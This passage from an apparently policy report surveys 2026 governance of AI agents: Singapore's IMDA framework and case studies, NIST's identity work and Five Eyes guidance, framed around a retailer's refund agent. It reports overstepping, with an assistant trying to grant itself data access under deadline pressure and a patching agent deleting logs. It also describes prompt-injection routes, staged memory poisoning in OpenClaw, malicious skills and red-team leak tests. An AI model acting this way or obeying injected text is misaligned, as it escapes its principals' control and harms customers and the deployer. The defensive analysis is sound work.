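IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The new version added two risk factors, a discussion of what can go wrong when several agents interact, ways to detect careless approvals, advice on choosing between fixed rules and prompts, and a process for reviewing changes. An update on 5 June added another case study, from the drug company MSD. IMDA appears to have published no later version by early November. Teo was still referring deployers to the framework in October, according to CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable*.

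Version 1.5 includes 15 case studies. Apart from IMDA's study of one open-source agent, they are organisations' accounts of their own or their clients' work, and none has a control group. They show how a deployer can put a recommendation into practice, but not whether doing so reduced harm. IMDA invites organisations to submit examples of responsible deployment, so a company whose controls failed has little reason to respond.

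### Impact and likelihood

IMDA treats risk as a combination of impact (how bad a failure would be) and likelihood (how probable it is). It lists five factors for each, and access to external systems is in both lists. The table applies these factors to the retailer's support agent.

| Factor | The retailer's agent |
|---|---|
| **Impact** | |
| Tolerance for error in this use | One wrong $18 refund is cheap, but the agent handles 10,000 requests a month |
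| Access to sensitive data | Names, addresses and orders; worse if long-term memory keeps them between conversations |
| Access to external systems | It can send data to the payment company and to customers' inboxes |
| Scope of actions | It can change things as well as read them, but only through a few tools |
| Reversibility | Staff can correct an address; a refund or an email is hard to take back |
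| **Likelihood** | |
| Autonomy | It decides refunds of up to $50 alone |
| Task complexity | Looking up an order is simple; judging a claim of damage is not |
| Exposure to external systems | Any stranger can send it text |
| Outside provider | The retailer cannot inspect the supplier's model |
| System complexity | Low, since there is only one agent |

IMDA gives no weights or cut-off scores, so two careful retailers could fill in the same table and disagree about whether to go ahead. The factors are more useful for comparing designs than for making that decision. If the retailer switches off long-term memory, a leak exposes less data and nothing else in the table gets worse. IMDA also points out that a fixed workflow may suit some tasks better than an agent. Some risk will remain whatever the deployer does, and the organisation has to decide whether it can accept that risk.

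Adding a second agent would change the last row. In one of IMDA's examples, a support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. Each agent does its job correctly, but the customer is offered a refund and then denied it.

To address attacks, IMDA recommends taint tracing, which means mapping every route that untrusted text can take through a system. At the retailer, a gift note enters the order record, the lookup tool copies it into the model's input, and the model can then request a refund. A complaint passes through the analysis script into a weekly report that may influence purchasing. Mapping both routes shows the retailer that a check on the refund tool would not protect the report.

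#### Dayos's three tiers

Dayos, a company that sells automation software, replaced its own system for internal IT requests with an agent. It first scored every type of request, or ticket, on three questions: how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. IMDA reports the result:

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent does |
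|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Acts once the user confirms; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections, accounting codes | Finds the cause and proposes a fix; an engineer must approve it |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, software releases | Nothing; people do the work |

The change took 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. Dayos gives no error rate for any tier, so the figures are better evidence about cost than about safety.

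Dayos's first tier classes password resets as fully reversible. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, an engineer can change it back, but nobody can undo what the impostor read in the meantime. Asking the user to confirm doesn't help, because the user is the impostor. The scheme is easy to copy, but a retailer that copies it should ask what someone could do before the audit, as well as whether it can reverse the action.

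#### MSD's five levels

MSD, which has 75,000 employees, sorts its agents into five levels of agency based on their permissions, data and degree of human oversight. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, those in the middle get an impact assessment, and those at the higher levels may also need testing and a review by the company's systems architects. MSD decided that monitoring was not enough for the highest levels. It was building a runtime control into the gateway for its AI traffic, and would not enable those levels until the control was in place.

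By default, MSD also restricts agents that come with bought software to that software. A vendor has usually tested its agent on its own platform, but not on every combination of platforms a customer might connect. The retailer could likewise keep an agent built into its email service out of the order system until someone had tested the two together.

### Limits enforced by software

IMDA prefers limits that software enforces to limits written in a prompt. Kaptein and colleagues made the main argument for this, which is that a prompt can only make a forbidden action less likely. IMDA adds the practical point that users write prompts differently, whereas a company can define a system-level rule once and apply it to everybody. If a task has a fixed order of steps, the deployer should build that order into the workflow. For example, the retailer's harness could block the refund tool until the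 ownership check succeeds.

IMDA makes an exception for risks that are hard to define in advance, such as abusive content, where a model may be the better filter. If a limit is unreliable, the deployer should add monitoring or human review.

Cyber Sierra, which sells compliance software, built an agent that fills in security questionnaires from a company's past answers and policies. The agent kept relying on expired documents. The developers linked the documents in a graph with version numbers and expiry dates so that the agent received only current ones, instead of telling it to ignore old ones. The retailer could similarly remove last year's returns policy from the material its agent searches. Cyber Sierra says the agent cut a job of more than 100 hours to 15 minutes at one financial institution, but does not report how many answers were wrong before or after.

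Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, goes much further with its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total transfer. Protected hardware holds the salaries and bank details, checks every action against the credential and blocks any that it doesn't allow. The agent sees only reference numbers and general categories, so an injected instruction can't make it reveal a salary. A mistake can still get through if it stays within the credential's limits. For example, the maximum transfer includes a margin above base pay, which could cover a wrongly accepted expense claim.

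The infrastructure company Stability Solutions has 26 internal agents with wide access to company information and one public agent, Howard, that answers outsiders' questions. Employees read outsiders' messages before Howard receives them. This control is strong but slow, and the company expects to drop it as Howard improves. The company also relies on the internal agents' judgement, because they choose the information Howard may use. If one of them includes a trade secret by mistake, Howard's instructions are the main remaining protection. Limiting Howard to a fixed list of approved documents would be safer.

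#### Code execution and MCP servers

IMDA recommends an execution sandbox for risky work such as running code, but it doesn't prescribe an isolation technology. For MCP, it advises deployers to let agents connect only to approved servers and to sandbox any code execution. A company can also remove sensitive data and log each exchange at the MCP connection.

The retailer might approve the courier's tracking server and refuse a plug-in that an employee found online. Approval shouldn't be permanent, because the courier could later add a tool or change a description that the agent reads. An MCP control point also has no effect on tools the agent reaches in other ways, such as through a direct database connection.

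#### Identity and borrowed authority

IMDA recommends that every agent have a unique identity that other systems can verify cryptographically. The deployer should link it to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and keep all identities and permissions in one central register. Without a register, a company can lose track of the agents its teams have created, which IMDA calls agent sprawl. GovTech, the government's technology agency, was building an internal register of agents and the officers responsible for them by November, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026).

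As a rule of thumb, a person should not be able to give an agent more authority than the person has. If a team leader at the retailer can approve refunds of up to $100, they can't authorise the agent to pay $500. IMDA also wants the agent's permissions to expire, and the agent should not be able to pass them on.

IMDA asks deployers to record whether an agent is acting independently or for a particular user, and the support agent does both in one conversation. It looks up an order on the customer's authority, but to issue a refund it needs authority from the retailer, perhaps from the head of support. The log should record both sources of authority.

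David C's advice to reduce an agent's privileges while it reads untrusted text is still needed alongside this rule. Under IMDA's rule alone, the agent could still use the head of support's authority while reading a stranger's gift note.

IMDA concedes that current identity systems handle agents poorly. Most are designed for one individual with fixed permissions, while an agent may serve many people at once or create other agents to help it. Technical standards for agent identity were still in development.

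### Who approves, and how carefully

Human accountability starts with assigning duties, and IMDA suggests separate ones for senior managers, product teams, security teams and users. PwC Singapore divided duties in a similar way for an agent that drafts sections of internal reports. One person is accountable for the use case, a risk team advises on controls, the developers watch for model changes, and staff must check a draft before using it. At the retailer, someone should be responsible for the refund total. Glassman's client had nobody in that role, and its customer credits rose for weeks.

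IMDA then lists four kinds of action that may need an approval checkpoint:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or anything that could create legal liability
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data for good, making a payment or sending a message
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's job
- anything for which the user has asked to be consulted, such as purchases above a chosen amount

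Taken literally, the second item would require an employee to approve every refund and every reply the support agent sends. IMDA offers these items only as examples, and elsewhere describes having a person approve only critical steps, such as payments above a set amount. The retailer still has to choose the amount. It could require an employee's approval for all refunds above $50, any second refund on the same order, and any claim from a customer who has already made three that month.

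IMDA wants approval requests to be short and to make the risk clear, instead of presenting a long log. A useful request might read, "Refund $85 on order 5120 to the original card? Third claim this month. Photograph attached." For a complicated task, the employee may do better to edit the agent's plan than to accept or reject it whole. For a high-risk action, the company can require a written reason for the decision. The system should refuse an action if no approver is available, or if the action is of a new kind that no approval rule covers.

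#### Override rates and response times

MDDI defines automation bias as the tendency to trust an automated system too much because it has been reliable. This bias makes human approval weaker as agents improve. An employee who has seen 500 correct refund requests in a row has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one.

In version 1.5, IMDA therefore recommended tracking how often reviewers reject or change what the agent proposes (the override rate) and how long they take to decide (the response time). A low override rate may mean that reviewers approve everything, and a short response time may mean that they are tired or not really checking. IMDA also suggested looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'.

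Both figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Suppose an employee reviews 1,000 refund requests in a month and rejects 10, an override rate of 1%. The review was perfect if exactly those 10 should have been rejected, but if 50 should have been, the employee missed at least 40 and the override rate is still 1%. Response times are hard to interpret because four seconds may be enough to spot a duplicate order but far too little to examine a photograph. Employees who know someone is timing them can also leave a request open without reading it.

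The retailer could get a better measure by planting some requests it knows are wrong, with payment disabled. IMDA doesn't propose this test, but it would fit the advice to audit approvals regularly. If the employee catches 12 of 20 planted requests, the best estimate is that they catch 60% of bad requests. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, but even that range is more informative than an override rate.

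None of the 15 case studies gives an override rate or a response time, but two describe how companies try to keep reviewers attentive. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, reads files without asking but needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts for one session. Approval for a shell command can be permanent for a project, which saves time but could leave a broad rule in force long after the user has forgotten it. CodeBuddy reduces that risk by asking again when a command looks suspicious, even if it matches an approved pattern. It also explains complicated commands in plain language, which helps users who can't read the commands, provided the explanation is accurate.

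X0PA, which sells recruitment software, keeps people in charge of shortlists and final selection. Its agents give each candidate a score with reasons, and X0PA trains recruiters to recognise cases that the agents handle badly, such as unusual careers. The training addresses a weakness of approval checkpoints, because recruiters who don't know how the agent fails don't know what to look for. But the scores may also encourage recruiters to defer to them.

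A deployer can avoid some of this by giving the agent less to decide. Bank of Singapore, a subsidiary of OCBC, uses agents to draft memos on where a client's wealth came from. The agents extract figures, write and check, but they can't start a job themselves or decide whether to accept the client. A careless reviewer could still approve a wrong memo, but a person must act before any money moves or any account opens.

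#### Customers and staff

IMDA gives different advice for people who interact with an agent and people who work with one. Customers mainly need information. A retailer should tell them in the chat that they are dealing with an agent, what it can decide, how it uses their data and which person they can contact if it goes wrong. Workday, a maker of business software, gives users of its internal recruitment agents a factsheet on what each agent can do and what it can't, such as make a hiring decision.

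Staff also need training, partly to keep skills they could lose once the agent does the work. If the retailer's employees stop handling refunds, they may be unable to take over when the model is unavailable. The plan to answer customers by hand during an outage therefore depends on regular practice.

The payments company Ant International has been testing a way to involve staff earlier. An employee describes a task in ordinary language, and an "agent builder" proposes the steps, then turns them into code only after the employee confirms them. This lets a compliance officer correct a procedure before it runs, which is easier than spotting the same error in hundreds of separate requests.

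### Testing, release and later changes

IMDA recommends testing whether an agent completes its task, follows policy, uses its tools correctly and copes with errors. The tests should cover the whole workflow, because a test of only the final result would miss a fault such as a support agent paying the right customer the right amount without checking who owned the order. Deployers should repeat each test, vary the wording slightly, use realistic tools, and test multiple agents both separately and together. In January the government promised more detailed testing guidelines, and IMDA released a starter kit in October (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*).

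A joint trial by Google and Singapore's government is one of the more informative cases because it includes failures. The agents operated an ordinary computer through its screen and browser. In one test, an agent that helped people apply for social assistance included personal details that the application didn't need in a significant number of cases. Its logged reasoning showed that it sometimes considered the details relevant and sometimes assumed that it had to use all the information it had. In another test, a malicious chatbot told an agent to visit other web addresses, and in some instances the agent did. IMDA's summary gives no failure rates, but deployers can still use both tests.

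City Developments, a property company, wanted to know whether its internal agent would reveal information to employees who weren't authorised to see it. The consultancy Knovel Engineering tested seven user accounts against four business domains, making 28 combinations. The testers logged in with restricted accounts and asked about forbidden subjects indirectly over several messages. For instance, someone with access only to property data might ask about a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue. The testers compared the replies with those an authorised account received, so they could recognise a leak even when the agent didn't quote a document.

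Knovel also gave the agent partly correct versions of its hidden instructions and tool calls to see whether it would correct them. IMDA describes the method but not the results, so the case can guide similar tests but is not evidence that the company's access controls worked. The retailer could adapt the method by having a few test customers each try to learn about another's order.

(The organisers ran both trials in what they call sandboxes, meaning supervised programmes and not isolated environments.)

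#### GovTech's phased rollout

Testing can't cover everything, so IMDA advises deployers to start with experienced users, safer tools or less important systems. GovTech limited users, tools and systems when it introduced coding agents. It gave its own employees Windsurf and GitHub Copilot in October 2025 and added Claude Code in April 2026. In the first phase, the agents worked only on lower-risk systems and could not connect to MCP servers. During this phase, GovTech set up central logging and a controlled route to approved servers, which it attacked in tests.

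The second phase was beginning when IMDA published version 1.5. GovTech planned to extend the agents to developers in other government agencies and then to outside contractors. It would allow MCP servers one at a time, starting with the design tool Figma.

GovTech also changed how it isolated agents. Developers had needed complex local development containers and self-hosted infrastructure to reach approved MCP servers. GovTech replaced these with the coding tools' built-in sandboxes and an MCP gateway managed by Cloudflare, where available. Users could also choose sandboxes built into the operating system, which let the agent run some commands without asking each time.

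Built-in sandboxes often isolate less than a well-configured container, so GovTech may have given up some protection for convenience. That is defensible for trained staff on lower-risk systems, especially if developers would otherwise avoid the approved setup, but it would be harder to defend for contractors working on sensitive systems. GovTech reports no incident counts from either arrangement, so outsiders cannot tell how the change affected security.

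#### Logs that nobody can delete

IMDA recommends that deployers keep complete records and make records of failures impossible to delete. The retailer should therefore store its logs where neither the agent nor the support team can alter them. Since it can't remove entries later, it should record order numbers instead of names and addresses where possible.

Organisations also need to plan how they will respond to what the logs show. IMDA suggests alerts for events such as an attempt to open a forbidden system or a burst of repeated tool calls. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, but a serious one should pause the agent until a person has looked at it.

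#### Events that trigger a change review

Small changes can have large effects, especially when several agents depend on one another. IMDA names four kinds of event that should start a change review:

| Trigger | IMDA's examples | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Model update, tool modification | The supplier replaces the model |
| Environmental | New domain or business context | The retailer starts to sell medicines |
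| Performance | Anomalous or worse behaviour | Refunds double in a week |
| Regulatory | New compliance requirements | A new law lengthens the return period |

The depth of the review depends on the risk. A refined prompt may need only a light check. A new model or more autonomy may require a full governance review, and a change that affects high-stakes decisions may call for an immediate new risk assessment.

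Treating prompt changes lightly is questionable, since an edited instruction can matter as much as a new model. An employee can change "refund if the photograph shows damage" to "refund if the customer reports damage" in seconds. Prompt changes are minor only if the important limits are set outside the prompt. The retailer should sort changes by how they could affect refunds and data, whatever part of the agent they involve.

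### The advice on OpenClaw

OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent that Sidik and Rokach used in their experiments, is a hard case for the framework because its users value its wide access. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), published on 14 May, applies the framework's four dimensions to OpenClaw, with advice from companies and government agencies that had tried the agent.

By default, OpenClaw has all the privileges of the person who installs it, including access to their files and stored credentials. In a shared chat channel, it may accept instructions from anyone present. By late April, the tracking service OpenCVE listed more than 400 vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw, over 100 of them rated high and over 10 critical. The count partly reflects how many people were looking for vulnerabilities, and OpenClaw's developers had fixed many of them. OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, were another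 danger. The security firm Koi found 341 malicious skills on a public marketplace on 1 February and 824 by 16 February.

OpenClaw's long-term memory allows an attack in stages. In IMDA's example, an attacker plants one instruction to gather all the relevant data in one place when preparing a financial report, and another to export any such collection to an outside backup. Each instruction looks harmless, but together they make the agent leak the data the next time somebody asks for a financial report.

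IMDA advises against using the open-source version for critical systems, financial transactions or sensitive personal data. For other uses, its main recommendations are:

- Run OpenClaw on a separate device or cloud machine, without administrator rights.
- Use several agents with narrow jobs in place of one with access to everything.
- Put the kill switch, network limits and logging in a separate layer that the agent can't reach or change.
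- Keep real credentials out of the agent by using a credential proxy.
- Enforce approvals through the system, since the agent may lose or ignore a prompt.
- Save the logs permanently, because by default a restart erases them.

The third recommendation is the most useful for other agents. If the retailer's agent could edit its own network rules, they would not reliably restrict it, because the agent, or someone manipulating it, could change them at any time.

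IMDA also tells users to test a restriction by trying to break it, because a network rule, for example, may look correct and have no effect. They should ask the agent to read a forbidden file and confirm that it fails. To test approvals, they can tell OpenClaw to "clean up the folder" and check that it shows what it will delete and waits for approval. They should also refuse approval and check what happens.

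IMDA recommends rebuilding the agent's environment from a clean copy after a compromise. That may not be enough if poisoned memory is stored outside that environment, so the owner also has to check the memory and any connected services.

IMDA warns that basic containers or virtual machines may not isolate OpenClaw sufficiently. The reason it gives, that containers share the host's kernel, doesn't apply to virtual machines, but its broader advice to add network limits and separate identities does.

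### Guidance that nobody has to follow

Companies don't have to use the framework, and IMDA can't fine those that ignore it. Careful companies are the most likely to adopt voluntary guidance, and they probably need it least.

The government has replied that companies remain responsible for what their agents do. At the launch, Teo said it was "too early" to settle how to assign liability for an agent's errors, but that consumer protection law applies however a company provides its service (The Business Times, *Singapore unveils new framework to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents*). Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, told parliament in October that existing regulations also cover agents (The Business Times, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*).

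That reply is strongest when the harm is large and easy to trace. If an agent leaks a customer database, the retailer has a strong reason to have followed the guidance. That reason is weaker when each loss is small. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 2,000 refunds of $5 each. If only 2% of customers pursue a claim, the retailer repays $200 and keeps $9,800. Most customers may never learn that the refusal was a mistake, and without good logs the retailer may not either. Legal accountability also comes after the harm, while most of IMDA's controls exist to prevent it.

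The second argument for voluntary guidance is speed. IMDA revised its framework in under four months and published advice on OpenClaw about six months after the agent appeared. The EU has postponed its main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and later. But IMDA can move quickly partly because it leaves difficult questions to the reader. A law that required approval for "high-stakes" actions would have to define them, and a company could challenge the definition in court.

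For refunds of up to $50, guidance backed by consumer law is probably adequate. It is much less convincing for agents in hospitals, banks or essential services, where compensation may not repair the damage. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* describes the framework's risk areas as especially relevant to financial institutions and healthcare providers. By October, the government was considering stronger safeguards for high-risk uses. CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* reports that Teo told parliament these could include tighter regulatory oversight and independently verifiable evidence that safety measures work. The framework's case studies contain almost no such evidence.

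## US standards work and the Five Eyes guidance, February to September 2026

The United States was still collecting information when Singapore published its advice for deployers in January 2026. NIST, which had issued its general framework for AI risk three years earlier, spent 2026 on standards and security controls for agents, and most of that work was unfinished in December. American deployers got more detailed official advice on 1 May, when six cyber security agencies, two of them American, published joint guidance. The agencies belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

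### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched the initiative on 17 February. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* gives the reason: agents are useful only to the extent that they can work with outside systems and internal data, and companies may hold back if they can't trust agents or connect them. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes three lines of work:

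- **Industry-led standards:** NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines for industry to build on. It also wants the United States to lead in international standards bodies.
- **Open protocols:** NIST tries to remove obstacles to common ways for agents to communicate with tools and with one another. The National Science Foundation funds the security of open-source projects in this area.
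- **Research:** NIST studies how agents can prove their identity, and develops security tests that could help customers compare products.

None of this creates duties for deployers. Industry-written standards are likely to be practical, but companies have little reason to write requirements that their own products would fail.

CAISI had already issued a request for information in January. It asked how to measure and improve the security of agents in development and in use, according to ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026). Replies were due by 9 March. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents* (2026), a review of the replies, found that companies such as Okta and Cloudflare wanted each agent to have its own verifiable identity, limited authority and credentials that software can revoke at machine speed. Okta has a commercial interest in this because it sells identity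 services. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, warned in its reply that installed identity systems cannot yet provide the fine detail that people and agents expect.

#### The planned security overlays

NIST's overlays for SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, could have the most force of any part of its work, because US federal agencies have to apply the catalogue and many of their suppliers follow it too. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. For example, an overlay for agents could explain how to apply least privilege, which is already in the catalogue, to each tool.

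NIST proposed five overlays in August 2025, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) put both agent overlays in the last volume of a planned series. NIST intended to release drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June 2026 and finish the series in 2027. On 2 December, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed the agent overlays as proposed. The only overlay text on the page was a January outline for predictive AI, which classifies things or makes forecasts.

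The page's title reflects an executive order of 29 September that required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST renamed several projects as a result but left older documents unchanged.

#### What was finished by December

| NIST's work | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Request for information on agent security | Closed on 9 March |
| Concept paper on agent identity | February draft; summary of comments released |
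| Practice guide on agent identity | Planned |
| Two blog posts on agent identity | Published on 27 August and 27 October |
| Guidelines on protecting access tokens | Final since 15 September |
| Overlays for single and multiple agents | Proposed, with no draft on the project page |
| Guidance on responding to incidents with deployed agents | Planned |

The finished guidelines cover access tokens and are mainly for federal agencies and cloud providers. MeriTalk's *CISA, NIST Finalize Cloud Identity Token Security Guidelines* notes that they include only high-level considerations for AI. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of voluntary practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes the broader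 incident guidance as still to come. A retailer that wanted a finished NIST standard for its support agent therefore had nothing to adopt.

### How an agent proves its identity and authority

The identity work is further along. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed a project to try out existing identity standards on agents (*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). They asked how a company should identify an agent, how the agent can prove its identity, and how the company should decide what the agent may do. They also asked how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions a task will need. NIST received about 650 replies, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.

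NIST's August blog post, *Back to the Future*, drew on those replies to describe deployers' mistakes. One common shortcut was to give an agent a person's login. If the retailer's support agent used a manager's account, it would have all of the manager's access, and the log would show its refunds as the manager's.

#### Delegating a customer's authority

Suppose a customer asks the retailer's agent to change the delivery address on order 5120. With existing standards, the retailer could handle the request like this:

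1. When the harness starts, an identity service checks which program is running and issues it a certificate that expires within an hour. SPIFFE, a framework for giving programs cryptographic identities, supports this step.
2. The customer logs in, and the harness receives a token for her session. A token is a signed digital pass that other software can check.
3. The harness sends its certificate and her token to an authorisation server. The server returns a new token that names the customer as the person represented and the agent as the one acting for her.
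4. The new token permits one action, the address change on order 5120, and expires after five minutes.
5. The order service checks the token, changes the address and records both names.

The third and fourth steps use extensions of OAuth, a standard for giving software limited access to an account. MCP also relies on OAuth to authorise agents. For a refund, the token would have to carry the retailer's authority instead.

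Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* shows why the narrow permission matters. In a company's test, an assistant was supposed to file requests for access to data. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant tried to grant the access itself. No attacker was involved. A token that permitted only the filing of one request would have blocked the attempt.

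Security specialists call a related problem the "confused deputy", in which a trusted program uses its authority on behalf of somebody who shouldn't have it. The article also recommends that a person confirm risky actions with something the agent cannot produce, such as a passkey tap. If the agent can click the approval button itself, a record of approval doesn't show that a person approved the action.

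#### Short-lived credentials and revocation

Many agents carry API keys, which are long-lived passwords for software. Anyone who copies one can use it, and deployers often leave keys in settings files or logs. A token that expires in five minutes is much less useful to a thief. NIST also recommends tokens that work only if the sender can prove it holds the matching private key, so a copied token is useless without that key.

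If a stolen token allowed any number of $50 refunds, a thief using a script that made one request a second could take $15,000 in the five minutes before the token expired. The retailer should therefore make each refund token valid for one order and one use. Short lifetimes also don't protect against prompt injection, because a manipulated agent uses its own valid token.

Revocation means cancelling a credential before it expires. This is difficult because many services check a token's signature themselves, without contacting the server that issued it, and so keep accepting a cancelled token until it expires. The retailer can have the service check every request with the issuing server, which adds a delay, or it can keep token lifetimes so short that a cancelled token soon expires anyway.

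The keys that sign the tokens need the strongest protection. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an attack in which foreign hackers used a stolen signing key to forge tokens and took more than 60,000 emails from one US agency. Anyone who stole the retailer's signing key could make new tokens for any agent, regardless of how long each token lasts.

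#### Agents that create other agents

Delegation becomes harder when an agent starts others. For example, the support agent might start one helper to examine the photograph of a broken mug and another to ask the courier's agent about the parcel. The photograph helper should not inherit permission to pay refunds, and the courier should learn nothing about the customer's other orders. NHI Mgmt Group's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* explains that OAuth can represent one party acting for another, but that identity and permissions can fragment when agent A delegates to agent B, which then calls agent C. New specifications such as Transaction Tokens are designed to carry the original request along the chain and reduce the authority at each step.

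Keeping a register of these agents is also difficult. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that an agent can exist for seconds and anyone can copy it at scale. If the retailer's agent started three helpers for each of its 10,000 monthly refund requests, it would create about 1,000 identities a day. A register that staff updated once a week would miss nearly all of them. Some credentials might also remain valid after the agents that used them have stopped, so when the retailer stops the support agent, its software has to find and cancel the helpers' credentials as well.

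*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes a shared control layer that would revoke access consistently across agent protocols. NIST published its own principles in October, as ten tenets set out by Booth and three co-authors in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). In Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, a deployer should be able to trace each agent to whoever launched it, give it minimal and temporary access, and keep a record of its actions that the agent cannot alter. NIST accepts that current technology does not fully meet every tenet.

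Customers' agents are a further problem for the retailer, which may be unable to tell a shopper from a personal shopping agent that has her password. Booth and colleagues left outside agents from untrusted sources out of their first project. NIST has since decided to study consumer uses as well, but standards for linking a shopper's agent to the shopper are at an early stage.

### The Five Eyes guidance

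The Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) on 1 May, jointly with America's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and National Security Agency (NSA), and the national cyber security centres of Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The advice is voluntary and meant for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies. The agencies want organisations to treat agents as part of ordinary cyber security, and to consider whether they could drop a repetitive task instead of automating it.

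They sort the risks into five categories and illustrate each with an invented scenario:

| Category | What can go wrong | The agencies' scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has too much access, or someone steals its identity | An attacker takes over a minor tool, inherits a procurement agent's access and approves payments |
| Design and configuration | The deployer checks permissions too rarely or separates systems poorly | An attacker gets in through a scheduling component and moves from a support agent to the agents for billing and refunds |
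| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or someone manipulates it | An insider asks a patching agent to clean up the firewall logs as well, and it deletes them |
| Structural | A fault spreads through connected agents and tools | Agents keep handing each other unclear subtasks until the system is overloaded, and one then selects a malicious tool |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish which decision caused the harm | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and scattered logs hide where the error began |

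The categories overlap. The patching agent could delete the logs only because the company had let it write almost anywhere on the computer, so its case involves privilege at least as much as behaviour. The scenarios also don't show how common each problem is.

The design scenario is closest to the retailer's situation. The support agent's permissions were checked at start-up, and the system kept relying on the result after an attacker took over one component. The retailer can avoid this by having the order and refund services check permissions at every call.

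#### Advice from design to operation

At the design stage, the agencies want developers to give each agent its own cryptographic identity and list it in a trusted register. Other systems should refuse any agent that isn't in the register. Developers should also define the order of an agent's steps where they can, and separate agents that do different jobs.

During **development**, teams should test agents in sandboxes, attack them deliberately, and vary their tools and degree of autonomy. For instance, testing an agent with its refund tool switched off gives little evidence of how it will behave with the tool on. The agencies also recommend a way to return to an earlier working version and filters for injected instructions, though they describe such filters as only a partial remedy.

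Deployers should keep a trusted register of **third-party components**, allow only approved versions of tools, and ask for a software bill of materials, which lists the parts inside a product. A recommendation specific to language models is that tool descriptions should use a standard, neutral form, because agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. Otherwise, a courier could win the retailer's business by describing its tracking tool as the best and most reliable.

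For **deployment**, the agencies recommend giving an agent little access at first and expanding it as evaluations justify. If the agent is uncertain, it should stop and refer the case to a person. A second agent can check new tasks against policy before the first agent starts them.

In **operation**, staff should monitor the agent's tool calls, memory and permission changes as well as its final answers. They should compare the agent's account of its work with independent system logs. This would reveal a discrepancy if the retailer's agent reported checking who owned an order but the order system had no record of the check.

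The guidance recommends more than 100 practices without ranking them. A national power company may have the staff to work through them all, but a small retailer will have to choose which to adopt. The agencies also offer no measurements of how well the practices work. They concede that current tests of agents are so sensitive to small changes that reliable validation is "nearly impossible".

#### Isolation, privileges and human approval

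The agencies' advice on isolation is brief. They advise deployers to divide their systems so that a failure in one agent cannot spread, put high-risk agents in separate domains, and prevent agents from writing to the logs. They mention sandboxes for testing and for limiting early deployments, but they don't compare containers with virtual machines or explain how to set network limits, so deployers need the vendors' manuals for those details.

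The agencies are much more demanding about privileges. An agent should receive extra credentials only when it needs them for a particular high-impact action, and should present fresh cryptographic proof of its identity before every privileged call. It should never be able to change its own privileges. If it delegates authority to another agent, the grant should expire and leave a record. The agencies also want agents to prove that they are running unmodified code. This would reveal a tampered harness but not an injected instruction, because an injection changes the text the model reads, not the code.

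The agencies say that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when an agent needs human approval. This rules out letting a language model decide when to ask, as one did in Cheng and colleagues' logs. The agencies also say that an agent should not take a high-impact action without prior approval, and that a person should review any request to delete logs.

The agencies suggest that several agents jointly approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve actions with high stakes. But agents that use the same model may all accept the same false claim, so a fixed rule such as a refund limit would be a better second check.

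The agencies give network egress as an example of an action that may need approval. A coding agent makes many outgoing connections in an hour, so requiring approval for each one would recreate the approval fatigue that led companies to adopt sandboxes. The guidance does not discuss this problem, but NIST's August post does, comparing it to attacks in which criminals send so many login prompts that the victim eventually taps "approve". The post mentions approved "flight plans" as one remedy. For example, an employee could approve a plan for a batch of address changes, and the agent would need further approval only to depart from the plan.

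### The Canadian version, Britain's role and the ETSI standard

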